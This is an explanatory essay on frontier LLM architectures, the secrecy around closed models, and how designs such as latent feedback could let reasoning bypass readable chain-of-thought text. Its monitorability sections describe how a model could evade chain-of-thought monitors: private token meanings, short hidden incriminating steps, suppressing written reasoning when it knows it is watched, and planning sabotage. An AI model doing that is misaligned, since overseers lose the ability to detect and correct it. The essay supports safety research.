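# Are frontier AI models still standard transformers? Architecture secrecy and its effect on safety research

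## What counts as a standard transformer

Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks that generate text. Most of them descend from the transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The meaning of *standard transformer* has shifted slightly since then. It now usually refers to a decoder-only network that passes each token (a word or a piece of a word) once through a fixed stack of distinct blocks and produces text by predicting one token at a time. Developers mostly do not disclose whether the leading commercial models of 2026 still fit that description.

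When a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, anyone can download the files and read off the architecture. But the leading commercial models run on their developers' own servers, and customers only send text and receive text back. Outsiders cannot determine the architecture from these exchanges. For example, nothing in a reply shows whether it came from a network of 64 distinct blocks or one that runs 32 blocks twice.

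The public instead has general statements, expert guesses and press reports. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) says that the transformer underlies nearly all frontier AI systems. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who may well have known, but they signed as individuals and did not say which systems were the exceptions. In *Beyond Standard LLMs*, the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka puts GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 in the same family as the open models he dissects. This is an expert's inference, as he cites no disclosure by their developers. In September 2026 the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs tokens through the same layers more than once. Raschka thought this highly likely and said he could have checked it if the weights had been published.

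### One token's path through the network

A program called a tokenizer splits a prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 37,000 entries in the 2017 English–German translation model. The network then looks up each token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that was 512 long in the 2017 base model. Attention by itself ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a second list of numbers, built from sine and cosine waves, that marks the token's position.

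This list of numbers is the start of what engineers call the residual stream, a running sum that travels up through the network. Each layer takes the sum as it stands, computes something from it, and adds the result. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, write the input to layer $l$ at position $t$ as

$$x_{t,l} = \sum_{i<l} v_{t,i}$$

where $v_{t,0}$ is the embedding and $v_{t,i}$ is the output of the $i$-th layer. A late layer therefore receives the original embedding together with everything the layers below have added to it.

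The layers come in pairs, and each pair makes up a block. The first layer of the pair is attention, the only place where one position takes in information from another. At every position the network multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It then computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

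Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables of queries, keys and values, with one row per position. The product $QK^{T}$ scores how well each query matches each key. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplying by $V$ averages the values using those weights. For instance, a high weight on an earlier "suspension" when processing "bridge" would add information about "suspension" to the stream at "bridge".

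The symbol $d_k$ is the length of a key. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with keys of length 64, scores would typically be around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls, so they divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The layer also has a mask, which sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity so that a token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. The network runs several attention computations, or heads, in parallel (eight in the 2017 base model), then joins their outputs and projects them back to full width.

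The second layer of the block is a feedforward network, which works on each position separately:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

In the 2017 model, the matrix $W_1$ and the offset $b_1$ expand the 512 numbers to 2,048, the maximum replaces negative values with zero, and $W_2$ and $b_2$ bring the result back to 512. The next block repeats both operations with its own weights. A block application is one pass of a token's state through one block. In a standard transformer, the number of block applications per token equals the number of blocks.

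After the last block, a final matrix gives every entry in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software samples one token from them, perhaps "collapsed", and feeds it into the bottom of the stack as the next input.

To avoid recomputing the keys and values of all earlier tokens for each new one, the software keeps them in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache. In each block, the memory needed per token is the number of heads times the width of a head, times two (a key and a value), times the bytes per number. With the dimensions of the 2017 model and two bytes per number, every token of context adds 2,048 bytes per block to the cache.

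The cache is a hidden memory in which a model could carry on a train of thought from token to token, but only higher layers can use what a given layer has produced. The keys and values of block 20 come from the stream as it enters block 20, and only block 20 at later positions uses them. It adds what it takes from them to the stream, which continues up to the higher blocks. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls such states "depth-frozen". The output of the top layer never enters the cache. Only the sampled token returns to the bottom, and with a vocabulary of 37,000 it can carry at most about 15 bits. The top layer's output, which the token replaces, consists of 512 numbers at 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits.

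### How far designs depart from it

The 2017 network was a translator with two stacks of six blocks, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the output. Language models kept only the decoder, and engineers have since replaced most of its parts. Raschka (2025) describes the usual changes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*. Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, replaced fixed position encodings. A gated function called SwiGLU replaced simpler activation functions, and most developers moved and simplified the normalization steps. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the KV cache. Raschka writes in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* that this last change leaves the overall decoder design largely the same. Developers are still changing the design.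 Raschka noted on the release of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, that it replaces rotary encoding with a learned position bias and adds short convolutions to every block.

Other departures go further:

- A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the feedforward layer with many smaller ones and a router that sends each token to a few of them.
- Hybrid attention swaps a share of the full attention layers for cheaper ones, many of which carry a running memory of fixed size in place of a growing cache.
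- A looped transformer applies the same blocks to a token several times before it produces output.
- Latent feedback passes internal states from a high layer at one token to a lower layer at the next.
- Text diffusion gives up writing from left to right and fills in many tokens at once over several rounds of revision.

The designs are ordered by how they change the path information takes through the model. Mixture-of-experts layers leave the path unchanged, while hybrid attention changes how positions exchange information. Loops lengthen the path by repeating layers. Latent feedback sends internal states from later layers back to earlier ones, which the standard design doesn't do, and diffusion replaces token-by-token generation.

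### Three readings of "still a standard transformer"

Under the strictest definition, a standard transformer keeps the 2017 design unchanged. The decoder-only models that followed all fail this test, so using it to decide whether frontier models are standard gives an answer that isn't very useful.

Under a second definition, a standard transformer is any model in the same decoder-only family, meaning that it passes each token once through a stack of distinct blocks and generates text one token at a time. Engineers classify models roughly this way. A model can use new position encodings or mixture-of-experts layers and still qualify, but not if it loops through its blocks or generates text by diffusion. Models with hybrid attention are harder to classify. Raschka treats Qwen3-Next, where three of every four attention layers are linear, as a transformer with some non-transformer parts, and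 IBM's Granite 4.0 as a non-transformer with some transformer parts, but he grants that the two could be grouped together.

The remaining definition counts a model as standard, whatever its components, if any long piece of reasoning has to pass through written text before the answer. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), written at the AI safety group Redwood Research, reviews existing and proposed architectures with this concern in mind. The last column of the table follows the paper's judgments where it gives them.

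| Departure | 2017 design unchanged? | Decoder-only family? | Must long reasoning pass through text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed components | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hybrid attention | No | Borderline | Yes, though somewhat more can happen between tokens |
| Looped transformer | No | No | Yes with few loops; no if loops at different depths share a KV cache |
| Latent feedback | No | Often yes | No |
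| Text diffusion | No | No | Yes if only tokens pass between rounds; no if internal states do too |

A model can fit the second reading without fitting the third, or the third without the second. For example, a model that runs 32 blocks twice is outside the decoder-only family as defined above, but it applies blocks 64 times per token, the same as a model that runs 64 separate blocks once. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) argues that the model with repeated blocks is no harder to monitor than the one with separate blocks, and perhaps slightly easier, because repeated weights limit what the network can express.

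Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer, built largely at Microsoft, shows the opposite case. It is a decoder-only model with distinct blocks, each token goes through them once when it generates text, and the output is ordinary text. One thing differs. The input for the next token is no longer the embedding $e_t$ of the sampled token alone. The model combines it with $h_{t-1}$, the top-layer state from which it has just sampled that token:

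$$e_t \otimes h_{t-1} = W^{H}h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^{G}e_t)$$

The matrices $W^{H}$ and $W^{G}$ are learned, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The internal state supplies the content, and the written token controls how much of each entry passes through.

Whether this model is a standard transformer depends on the definition. It doesn't match the 2017 design, but it does belong to the transformer family, and Wang and colleagues describe the method as "preserving the standard transformer architecture". The route its reasoning takes is clearly not standard, because a full internal state now returns to the bottom of the stack at each token. Wang and colleagues add, correctly, that the total depth of computation over a long output grows no faster than before. But total depth is the wrong measure here, because it doesn't show whether the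 computation passes through written tokens. In an ordinary model the long path runs through those tokens, while this model also has a second path of the same length that doesn't pass through any words.

A developer could truthfully call its model a standard transformer without disclosing what safety researchers most want to know.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

That point comes from an informal argument by Korbak and colleagues about reasoning models, which produce a chain of thought (CoT), text that the model writes for itself before it answers or acts. They argue that hard tasks need working memory, a place to store intermediate results so that further steps can build on them. In a transformer, information can move up through the layers and, through attention, on to later tokens, but it can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through a token that the model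 has written.

A model with 60 blocks cannot solve a problem of 200 steps in one pass if each step depends on the one before and uses one block. The computation can move across any number of token positions, but each step takes it one block higher, so it reaches the top after 60 steps. To finish, it has to start again from the bottom at least three times, and each time its intermediate results have to fit into the tokens the model has written. A longer context or wider layers would not help, because they add parallel computation and the problem needs more sequential steps.

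*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) restates the argument as a picture. In an ordinary transformer, hidden paths lead only up or to the right. If a model's thoughts are internal states instead of words, the paths can also lead down, and their possible length grows with every thought. The paper also cites support from complexity theory. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time cannot be solved by a shallow circuit, however much it computes in parallel. One of them is a standard form of planning under uncertainty. The theorems concern inputs of growing size, so they do not establish where the limit lies for any particular model.

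The claim about wiring seems solid for standard transformers. Wang and colleagues, who were trying to improve performance, describe the same restriction and treat it as a bottleneck to remove. The claim Korbak and colleagues build on it, that people can by default understand the text the reasoning passes through, is more doubtful. The architecture doesn't ensure this, since a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues rely instead on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict human writing and so develops a strong tendency to use words as people do. They warn that heavy reinforcement learning might weaken this tendency, because it rewards right answers regardless of the wording that led to them.

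The argument also lacks a threshold for what counts as "long". If a model can do more in a single pass through its blocks, fewer tasks require it to write out its reasoning, and this can happen without any change to the architecture. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) observes that recent frontier models' gains on tasks done without a chain of thought are already casting doubt on the future of monitoring it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge two related gaps: the text may contain harmless reasoning while a short incriminating step stays inside the network, and some dangerous actions may require little reasoning.

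Even with these gaps, the argument makes architecture relevant to safety work. Developers use automated monitors to read a model's chain of thought and flag signs that it intends to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this can work. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and on hard enough tasks they have to. The tendency can fade with training, or a model that has worked out that it is being watched might override it. The second reason is stronger, because a model that has to plan a long sabotage step by step must put some of the plan into tokens. But this holds only as long as the network has no other way to carry its intermediate results, and latent feedback provides one.

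Some plans for assuring the safety of AI systems depend directly on this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The safety cases proposed in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) require that leading AIs "keep looking like LLMs" whose reasoning a monitor can follow. Korbak and colleagues only ask developers to weigh the loss before adopting an architecture without a readable chain of thought, and to record the decision in the model's system card, the document that reports its safety tests.

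Developers have commercial as well as scientific reasons to give up the restriction. Wang and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters and found that those using latent feedback matched or came close to standard models trained on about one and a half times as many tokens. Xiong and colleagues let every layer draw on the deeper layers of the previous token. This raised the average score of a model with four billion parameters on seventeen tests from 45.1% to 47.0%, with about 1.1% more computation per generated token. They list nine earlier designs that pass states between tokens in similar ways, including one from ByteDance's research group. These results give developers a reason to try such designs, although the models are small and the results do not show that the gains hold at the scale of a commercial system.

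Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore asks companies to disclose enough about their architectures for outside scientists to judge how much reasoning could happen outside the text. Using the product would be a poor substitute for that disclosure. Wang and colleagues' method does not change the attention layers or the layout of the KV cache, adds less than 1% to the work of generating a token, and still produces ordinary prose, so a customer whose model used it would probably notice only somewhat better answers.

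## Open-weight models: architectures anyone can inspect

An open-weight model normally comes with a configuration file that lists the layers, their types and their widths, and with code that runs them in order. The weights have to match that description, since a model with the wrong width or number of experts would not load. Looping is an exception, because a weights file with 32 blocks looks the same whether the network runs them once or twice. Only the configuration or the code gives the number of passes, but users would soon notice a false number because the model would perform badly when run that way.

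Outsiders can examine open-weight models in considerable detail. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, then the largest open model. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, counts 187 learned queries in the weights, which control how much each layer draws on earlier ones, and notes that the official code leaves one of them unused.

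### What the strongest open models are built from

The table covers five model families. The figures for Kimi K3 come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, and those for DeepSeek come from DeepSeek-AI's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The last two rows come from NVIDIA's and OpenAI's model cards. Active parameters are those the network uses for a given token.

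| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Layers | Attention | Layers with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 93 | Linear and full | 24 of 93 (26%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables | 8 billion for the prompt, 16 billion for the output | 40 | Compressed sparse and sliding-window | None |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 17 billion | Repeating groups of four | Linear and full | One in four |
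| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | 3 billion | 52, of which 29 exchange information between tokens | State-space and full | 6 of 29 (21%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5 billion | 36 | Sliding-window and full | 18 of 36 (50%) |

Nemotron 3 Nano is the small model in its family. The largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion per token, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

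All five are mixtures of experts that write one token at a time. They differ mainly in how a token accesses earlier text. A few strong models, however, keep ordinary attention throughout. MiniMax M2.5, which was very popular with developers in early 2026, uses plain grouped-query attention. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, says the series "retains the established Transformer" architecture, though it adds some new components to the attention layers. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses nearly the same words about a model whose attention works very differently.

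### How a mixture of experts routes a token

Kimi K3 has 93 layers, each with an attention part and a feedforward part. The feedforward part is an ordinary network in one layer and a mixture of experts in the other 92. Each of those 92 layers has 896 small feedforward networks, called experts, and a router picks 16 of them for each token. Two additional experts, called shared experts, process every token.

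When a token reaches one of these layers, its state is a list of 7,168 numbers. The router, itself a small learned matrix, computes a score for each of the 896 experts. The software keeps the 16 highest and converts them into weights. Next it shrinks the state to 3,584 numbers, a step that makes each expert cheaper to run. The 16 experts process the shortened list separately, and the layer adds up their outputs according to the weights. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* describes the last step: the layer expands the combined output back to 7,168 numbers, while the shared experts work at full width all along. Written as a formula, with $x$ as the state and $T$ as the set of chosen experts, the layer computes

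$$y = W_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(W_{\text{down}}\,x) \;+\; S_1(x) + S_2(x)$$

where $E_i$ are the routed experts, $g_i$ their weights, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ the shared experts. The result joins the residual stream, and the next layer makes a fresh choice with its own router.

The sizes on the model card show that nearly all the parameters are in the routed experts. Each expert is a gated feedforward network with three matrices and an internal width of 3,072, so it has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 parameters, or about 33 million. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the total is 2.72 trillion. A single token uses 16 of these experts per layer, which comes to 49 billion parameters. The rest of the 104 billion active parameters are in the shared experts, attention and other parts that every token passes through.

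Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which leaves others idle and poorly trained. DeepSeek counters this with a correction for each expert, which rises after every training step if the expert was underused and falls if it was overused. The correction affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get. In its first few layers, DeepSeek-V4 replaces the learned router with a fixed formula that assigns experts based only on the token's identity.

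The routing changes only which weights process a token. The token's state still passes through 93 blocks, as it would in a dense model with 93 layers.

### Memory that stops growing

Hybrid attention is a bigger change. A full attention layer needs its growing KV cache because softmax compares each new query with every earlier key. Linear attention drops the softmax, which permits a rearrangement:

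$$\sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i^{T} q_t) \;=\; \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i\, k_i^{T}\Big)\, q_t$$

To compute the left side, the software needs every key and value so far. To compute the right side, it needs only the matrix in brackets, which it can update as each token arrives and which stays the same size however many tokens there are.

The drawback is that everything goes into one matrix, where old entries interfere with new ones. Kimi Delta Attention, the linear layer in Kimi K3, reduces the interference by correcting what is already there. In slightly simplified notation, the update in *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) is

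$$W_t = W_{t-1}D_t + \beta_t\,\big(v_t - W_{t-1}D_t\,k_t\big)\,k_t^{T}$$

Here $W_{t-1}$ is the memory before token $t$, and the diagonal matrix $D_t$ first fades it. The layer then looks up the new key $k_t$ in the faded memory, subtracts the result from the new value $v_t$, and writes a share $\beta_t$ of the difference to memory. If a bug report first places the fault in one file and later corrects this to another, plain linear attention would add the second file to the first and return a blend of the two. With the subtraction, if $\beta_t$ is 1 and the key has length 1, looking up the same key afterwards returns exactly the new value.

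Qwen's version, Gated DeltaNet, uses the same correction but fades all of a head's memory at one rate, whereas Kimi's sets a separate rate for each feature of the key. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another hybrid model, compared the two in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Switching to Kimi's version raised math scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

State-space layers, such as the Mamba-2 layers in NVIDIA's Nemotron models, come from a different line of research but save memory in the same way, by carrying a state of fixed size that fades over time and takes in each new token. Mamba-2 adds the new information without first looking up and subtracting the old.

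Neither kind of layer can retrieve an exact detail from far back as reliably as full attention can. Raschka says Qwen's hybrids keep some full attention layers for this reason. The table's entry on Qwen3.5 also relies on Raschka, who writes that the model keeps the three-to-one design of Qwen3-Next. Other developers use nearly the same mix. The AliceAI model also uses three to one, and Kimi K3 uses full attention in every fourth layer and in the last. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) computed K3's share of full attention layers from its configuration file and found a median share of about one quarter across seven models from 2026.

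### A worked comparison of cache sizes

DeepSeek's engineers describe a common configuration for full attention in which each layer stores eight pairs of keys and values per token. Each key and each value is 128 numbers long, at two bytes per number, so one layer stores 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per token. A model with 93 such layers stores about 381,000 bytes per token, or 381 gigabytes for a text of a million tokens. That is more than a single current AI chip can hold, and it serves only one user.

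If 69 of the 93 layers switch to linear attention, as in Kimi K3, the remaining 24 need about 98 gigabytes for an ordinary cache. K3 has 96 attention heads, and if each keeps a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers at two bytes per number, the 69 linear layers together add only 0.2 gigabytes, regardless of text length. Below 768 tokens, a linear layer uses more memory than an ordinary one, because its fixed 3.1 megabytes equal the ordinary cache for 768 tokens. K3's actual cache is smaller than 98 gigabytes because its full attention layers use multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek design that stores one compressed list of numbers per token for all heads to share.

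DeepSeek has shrunk the cache further without linear attention. V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token in the part of its cache that grows with the text, so a million tokens take up 0.9 gigabytes. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the company's first model needed 437 times as much per token. That is about 389,000 bytes, close to the figure for the imaginary model with 93 layers.

Several savings multiply to give this result. DeepSeek-V4 already merged the keys and values of neighboring tokens into single entries. In some layers, a small scoring network called the indexer then selected a limited number of entries for each query. V4.1-Flash also lets many layers reuse the entries of a layer below and stores most of the cached numbers at about four bits each. Every layer has a sliding window over recent tokens to preserve nearby detail. Going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million now increases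 the arithmetic for each new token by only a quarter.

### Do the new layers open a hidden route?

Because these designs are public, anyone can check whether written tokens are still the only way back to the bottom of the stack.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash splits its 40 layers into a lower half, the encoder, and an upper half, the decoder. Unlike the encoder and decoder of the 2017 transformer, both halves process the same text and neither attends to later tokens. For long-range attention, every decoder layer uses keys and values computed from the output of layer 20. Most prompt tokens therefore never go through the upper half, so the model uses only half as many parameters to process the prompt as to generate text. Strictly, this breaks the definition of a standard transformer, but it appears to narrow the hidden route by which information passes between tokens without appearing in the text. Information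 computed in layers 21 to 40 can reach later tokens only through the short sliding attention windows or through the text itself.

Kimi K3 replaces the residual stream's plain running sum. It groups its layers into eight blocks and lets each layer weight the summaries of earlier blocks, drawing on at most nine sources. DeepSeek instead runs several residual streams in parallel and mixes them between layers. Both changes affect only what a layer receives from earlier layers at the same token, so neither lets information flow from later layers back to earlier ones.

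Linear attention adds a chain of updates that an ordinary attention layer lacks. Within a single layer, the memory after each token depends on the memory after the previous token, through the whole text. The chain is weak, though, because each update is a linear function of the old memory, so a long series of updates can be combined into one update of the same kind. The network cannot apply a full block of computation at each step.

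Open weights let researchers inspect a model's architecture, but researchers still have to test how the trained model uses its written reasoning. They can at least do so on a model that won't change between experiments.

### Text diffusion

In the common masked version of text diffusion, the network starts with a passage of blank tokens and predicts them all at once. The software keeps the most probable predictions, blanks out the rest and runs the network again. If each round fills in eight more tokens, a 256-token passage takes 32 runs, compared with 256 for an ordinary model. Each position can draw on text to its right as well as its left, so the network's computations for earlier positions change as later ones fill in. This rules out the simple KV cache of a left-to-right model.

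Diffusion is a way of generating text, and a model that uses it can still be a transformer. LLaDA, an open diffusion model from 2025 with eight billion parameters, is a transformer without the mask that hides later tokens. Inception Labs says that Mercury, a closed diffusion model it sells mainly for its speed, is also a transformer. Google DeepMind presented Gemini Diffusion as an experiment in May 2025 and published few details of its design. The public knows that both closed models use diffusion because their developers advertised it. None of the five models in the table uses diffusion.

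### Closed models whose weights came out later

A few models began as closed products and later became open, so researchers can compare what people knew before the release with what the files contained.

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok-1 in November 2023. Its model card accurately called the model an autoregressive transformer but left out its size and its mixture of experts. xAI published the weights in March 2024, revealing 314 billion parameters and 64 layers, with eight experts per layer and two active for each token. In August 2025 xAI also released the weights of Grok 2.5, its main model of the year before. Raschka lists it at 270 billion parameters. His earlier comparison of architectures describes a conventional design with a few large experts, which other developers had by then replaced with many small ones.

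OpenAI otherwise keeps its architectures secret, but it released gpt-oss as an open-weight model in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. The larger version has 128 experts per layer, of which four process each token, and every second attention layer attends only to the latest 128 tokens. GPT-3 also alternated full and local attention, as OpenAI reported in its 2020 paper. A less common feature of gpt-oss is a learned term in the softmax of each attention head, which lets the head's weights add up to less than one, so that it can in effect attend to nothing. DeepSeek-V4 uses the same technique, and the paper *DeepSeek-V4* credits an earlier academic paper and a 2025 OpenAI publication, most likely the gpt-oss model card.

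In the most recent case, Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a proprietary model. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would withhold the model's architecture and code. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that the team had rebuilt everything in nine months: "New infrastructure, new architecture, new data pipelines" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). According to systems-analysis.ru's encyclopedia entry *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, as of July Meta had not published a parameter count, a layer count or any details of expert routing, and claims that the model was dense or a mixture of experts were speculative.

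On August 10 Meta released a smaller open model, Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face (2026) described it as distilled from Muse to 30 billion parameters, meaning it learned from the larger model's outputs. Glimmer's architecture is weak evidence about Muse's, because distillation does not require the two models to share an architecture. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta also promised that day to open Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

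Meta released the weights on October 15 as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and a context of a million tokens. A day later, Raschka (2026) added a diagram of the model in *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*. The model has a mixture of experts that works on a shortened state, as in Kimi K3, and gated attention that mixes local and global layers. The American start-up Arcee AI had already released an open model with gated local and global attention in January. Wang may have meant only that the "new architecture" was new to Meta.

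The comparison has limits. Meta called the model that Wang described in April "small and fast by design" (Fortune, 2026) and planned to scale the design up, so version 1.2 may have a different base. The open version also differs from the product customers had used. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), Meta gave it extra safety training because it would run without Meta's own guardrails. Safety tests on the open files therefore don't automatically apply to the hosted 1.2. The architecture does seem to carry over, even to a later model, since Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3.

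### From open models to closed ones

The large open models are only weak evidence about the architectures of GPT, Claude and Gemini. An outsider who assumed in July 2026 that Muse Spark resembled the open models would have correctly guessed that it was a decoder-only mixture of experts, and the same guess would have been right for both Grok models. But the developers chose which models to open, and they may be more willing to publish a design when it reveals little. The Grok releases were also older models that xAI had replaced or was about to replace. A guess that was right for these three models could therefore be wrong for one that its developer intends to keep closed.

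Shared hardware constraints are a better argument. Every developer that sells long contexts has to store the cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* names memory capacity and the speed of moving data as the main obstacles to lower costs, and a closed developer with a million-token product faces the same obstacles. Running only a small part of the network for each token also saves money. The leading closed models are therefore likely to be mixtures of experts and to shrink the cache in some way, but we can't infer how from these constraints. Moonshot chose linear attention, DeepSeek chose compression and selection, and MiniMax kept plain grouped-query attention in M2.5. A company with more chips can also put off the problem for longer.

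Ideas also spread quickly between companies. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, adopted DeepSeek's latent and sparse attention, and Kimi K2.5 is an enlarged version of DeepSeek's V3 design with vision added. Researchers also bring ideas with them when they change jobs, and Meta staffed its new laboratory in 2025 partly with people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If those companies had been relying on a radically different architecture, traces of it might well have appeared in Muse Spark, but Raschka's summary of the files lists familiar parts. This is suggestive at most, because the researchers may have kept their former employers' secrets, and they left more than a year before the weights came out.

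Closed developers can read every open report and copy whatever they like, while open developers learn of closed developers' inventions only if somebody publishes them or changes jobs. Open models therefore show the minimum that closed developers have available, and closed developers may have techniques that no open model uses. Similarly, a company's open models may not show everything the company has developed. Alibaba, for example, never released the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of the Qwen3 generation.

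Benchmark scores offer a partial check on how much closed developers might be hiding about their architectures. On graduate-level science questions, Moonshot AI reports 93.5% for Kimi K3, against 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam without tools, K3 scored 43.5%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol at 44.5% but well behind Claude Fable 5 at 53.3%. A publicly known architecture was therefore enough to come near the best closed models of mid-2026 on some tests. This means a closed model's high scores alone are not evidence of an unusual design, though they don't rule one out. The remaining gaps could come from more compute, better data or a different architecture, and the scores can't show which. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

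OpenAI's choice to publish gpt-oss seems to me the weakest of the common arguments for similarity.

OpenAI knew the design of GPT-5 when it decided what gpt-oss would contain, and it had every reason to leave out anything competitors did not already have. The release shows that OpenAI can build a good small model from well-known parts, but it provides little evidence of how the company designs its largest ones.

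The inference is more reliable for some features than for others. It is fairly safe for mixture of experts, which nearly all the largest open models use and which every developer has the same financial reason to adopt. For the type of attention, it gives only a list of candidates. It is least reliable for looping, because none of the five models in the table reuses its blocks, and the open models that do, such as Nanbeige 4.2 and ByteDance's Ouro, have only about three billion parameters. That could mean that looping is not worthwhile at large scale, or that only a developer with far more compute has tried it at that scale and has not published the result.

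## GPT-4, Gemini and the reasons for withholding architecture

Developers' accounts of their own closed models should be better evidence than a comparison with open ones, and they once were. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, has a table of eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The table gives each model's number of layers, residual stream width, number and width of attention heads, batch size and learning rate. The largest model has a residual stream width of 12,288 and 96 layers, each with a feedforward network and 96 attention heads of width 128.

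Readers can check these figures against each other. If the stream has width $d$, the four attention matrices of a block hold $4d^2$ parameters. A feedforward network that expands the stream fourfold, as in the 2017 design, holds another $8d^2$. For 96 blocks this gives

$$96 \times 12 \times 12{,}288^2 \approx 174 \text{ billion}$$

and the token embeddings account for much of the rest. The table even contains what looks like a typing error. In the row for the model with 13 billion parameters, 40 heads of 128 numbers make 5,120, but the table gives a width of 5,140.

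The layer count also shows how much GPT-3 can compute between written tokens: 96 block applications.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls the model "Transformer-style" and says it learned to predict the next token in a document. The report contains "no further details about the architecture (including model size)", nor any about hardware, training compute, dataset construction or the training method. OpenAI attributes these omissions to competition and the safety implications of large models.

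On other subjects the report is full of detail. Readers can learn that GPT-4 scored 92% on an introductory sommelier exam, but not how many layers it has. In one place OpenAI found a way to publish a technical result and keep the sensitive number back. Its engineers had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from much smaller models. They fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

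where $C$ is training compute and $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was accurate. The chart that shows this measures compute in units of GPT-4's own total, so GPT-4 sits at exactly 1 and the reader never learns what the total was.

OpenAI also wrote that it planned to give further technical details to more third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. So in 2023 it already treated confidential disclosure and publication as separate decisions.

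### The leaks about GPT-4

In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz said in an interview that GPT-4 consisted of eight networks with 220 billion parameters each. A month later SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with 120 layers and about 1.8 trillion parameters. According to its report, the model has sixteen experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and a router picks two of them. OpenAI has not confirmed either account.

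The two accounts disagree on the number of experts but nearly agree on the total number of parameters, since eight times 220 billion is 1.76 trillion and sixteen times 111 billion is 1.78 trillion. The match could come from two independent sources or from one rumor that changed as it spread to both men. A mixture of experts is plausible either way, because Google had published several such models by then and the design saves money. The layer count has much weaker support, and it is the figure that bears on how long GPT-4 could reason without generating text. The term "Transformer-style" fits both accounts, but it would also fit a dense model with 60 layers.

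### One line from Google

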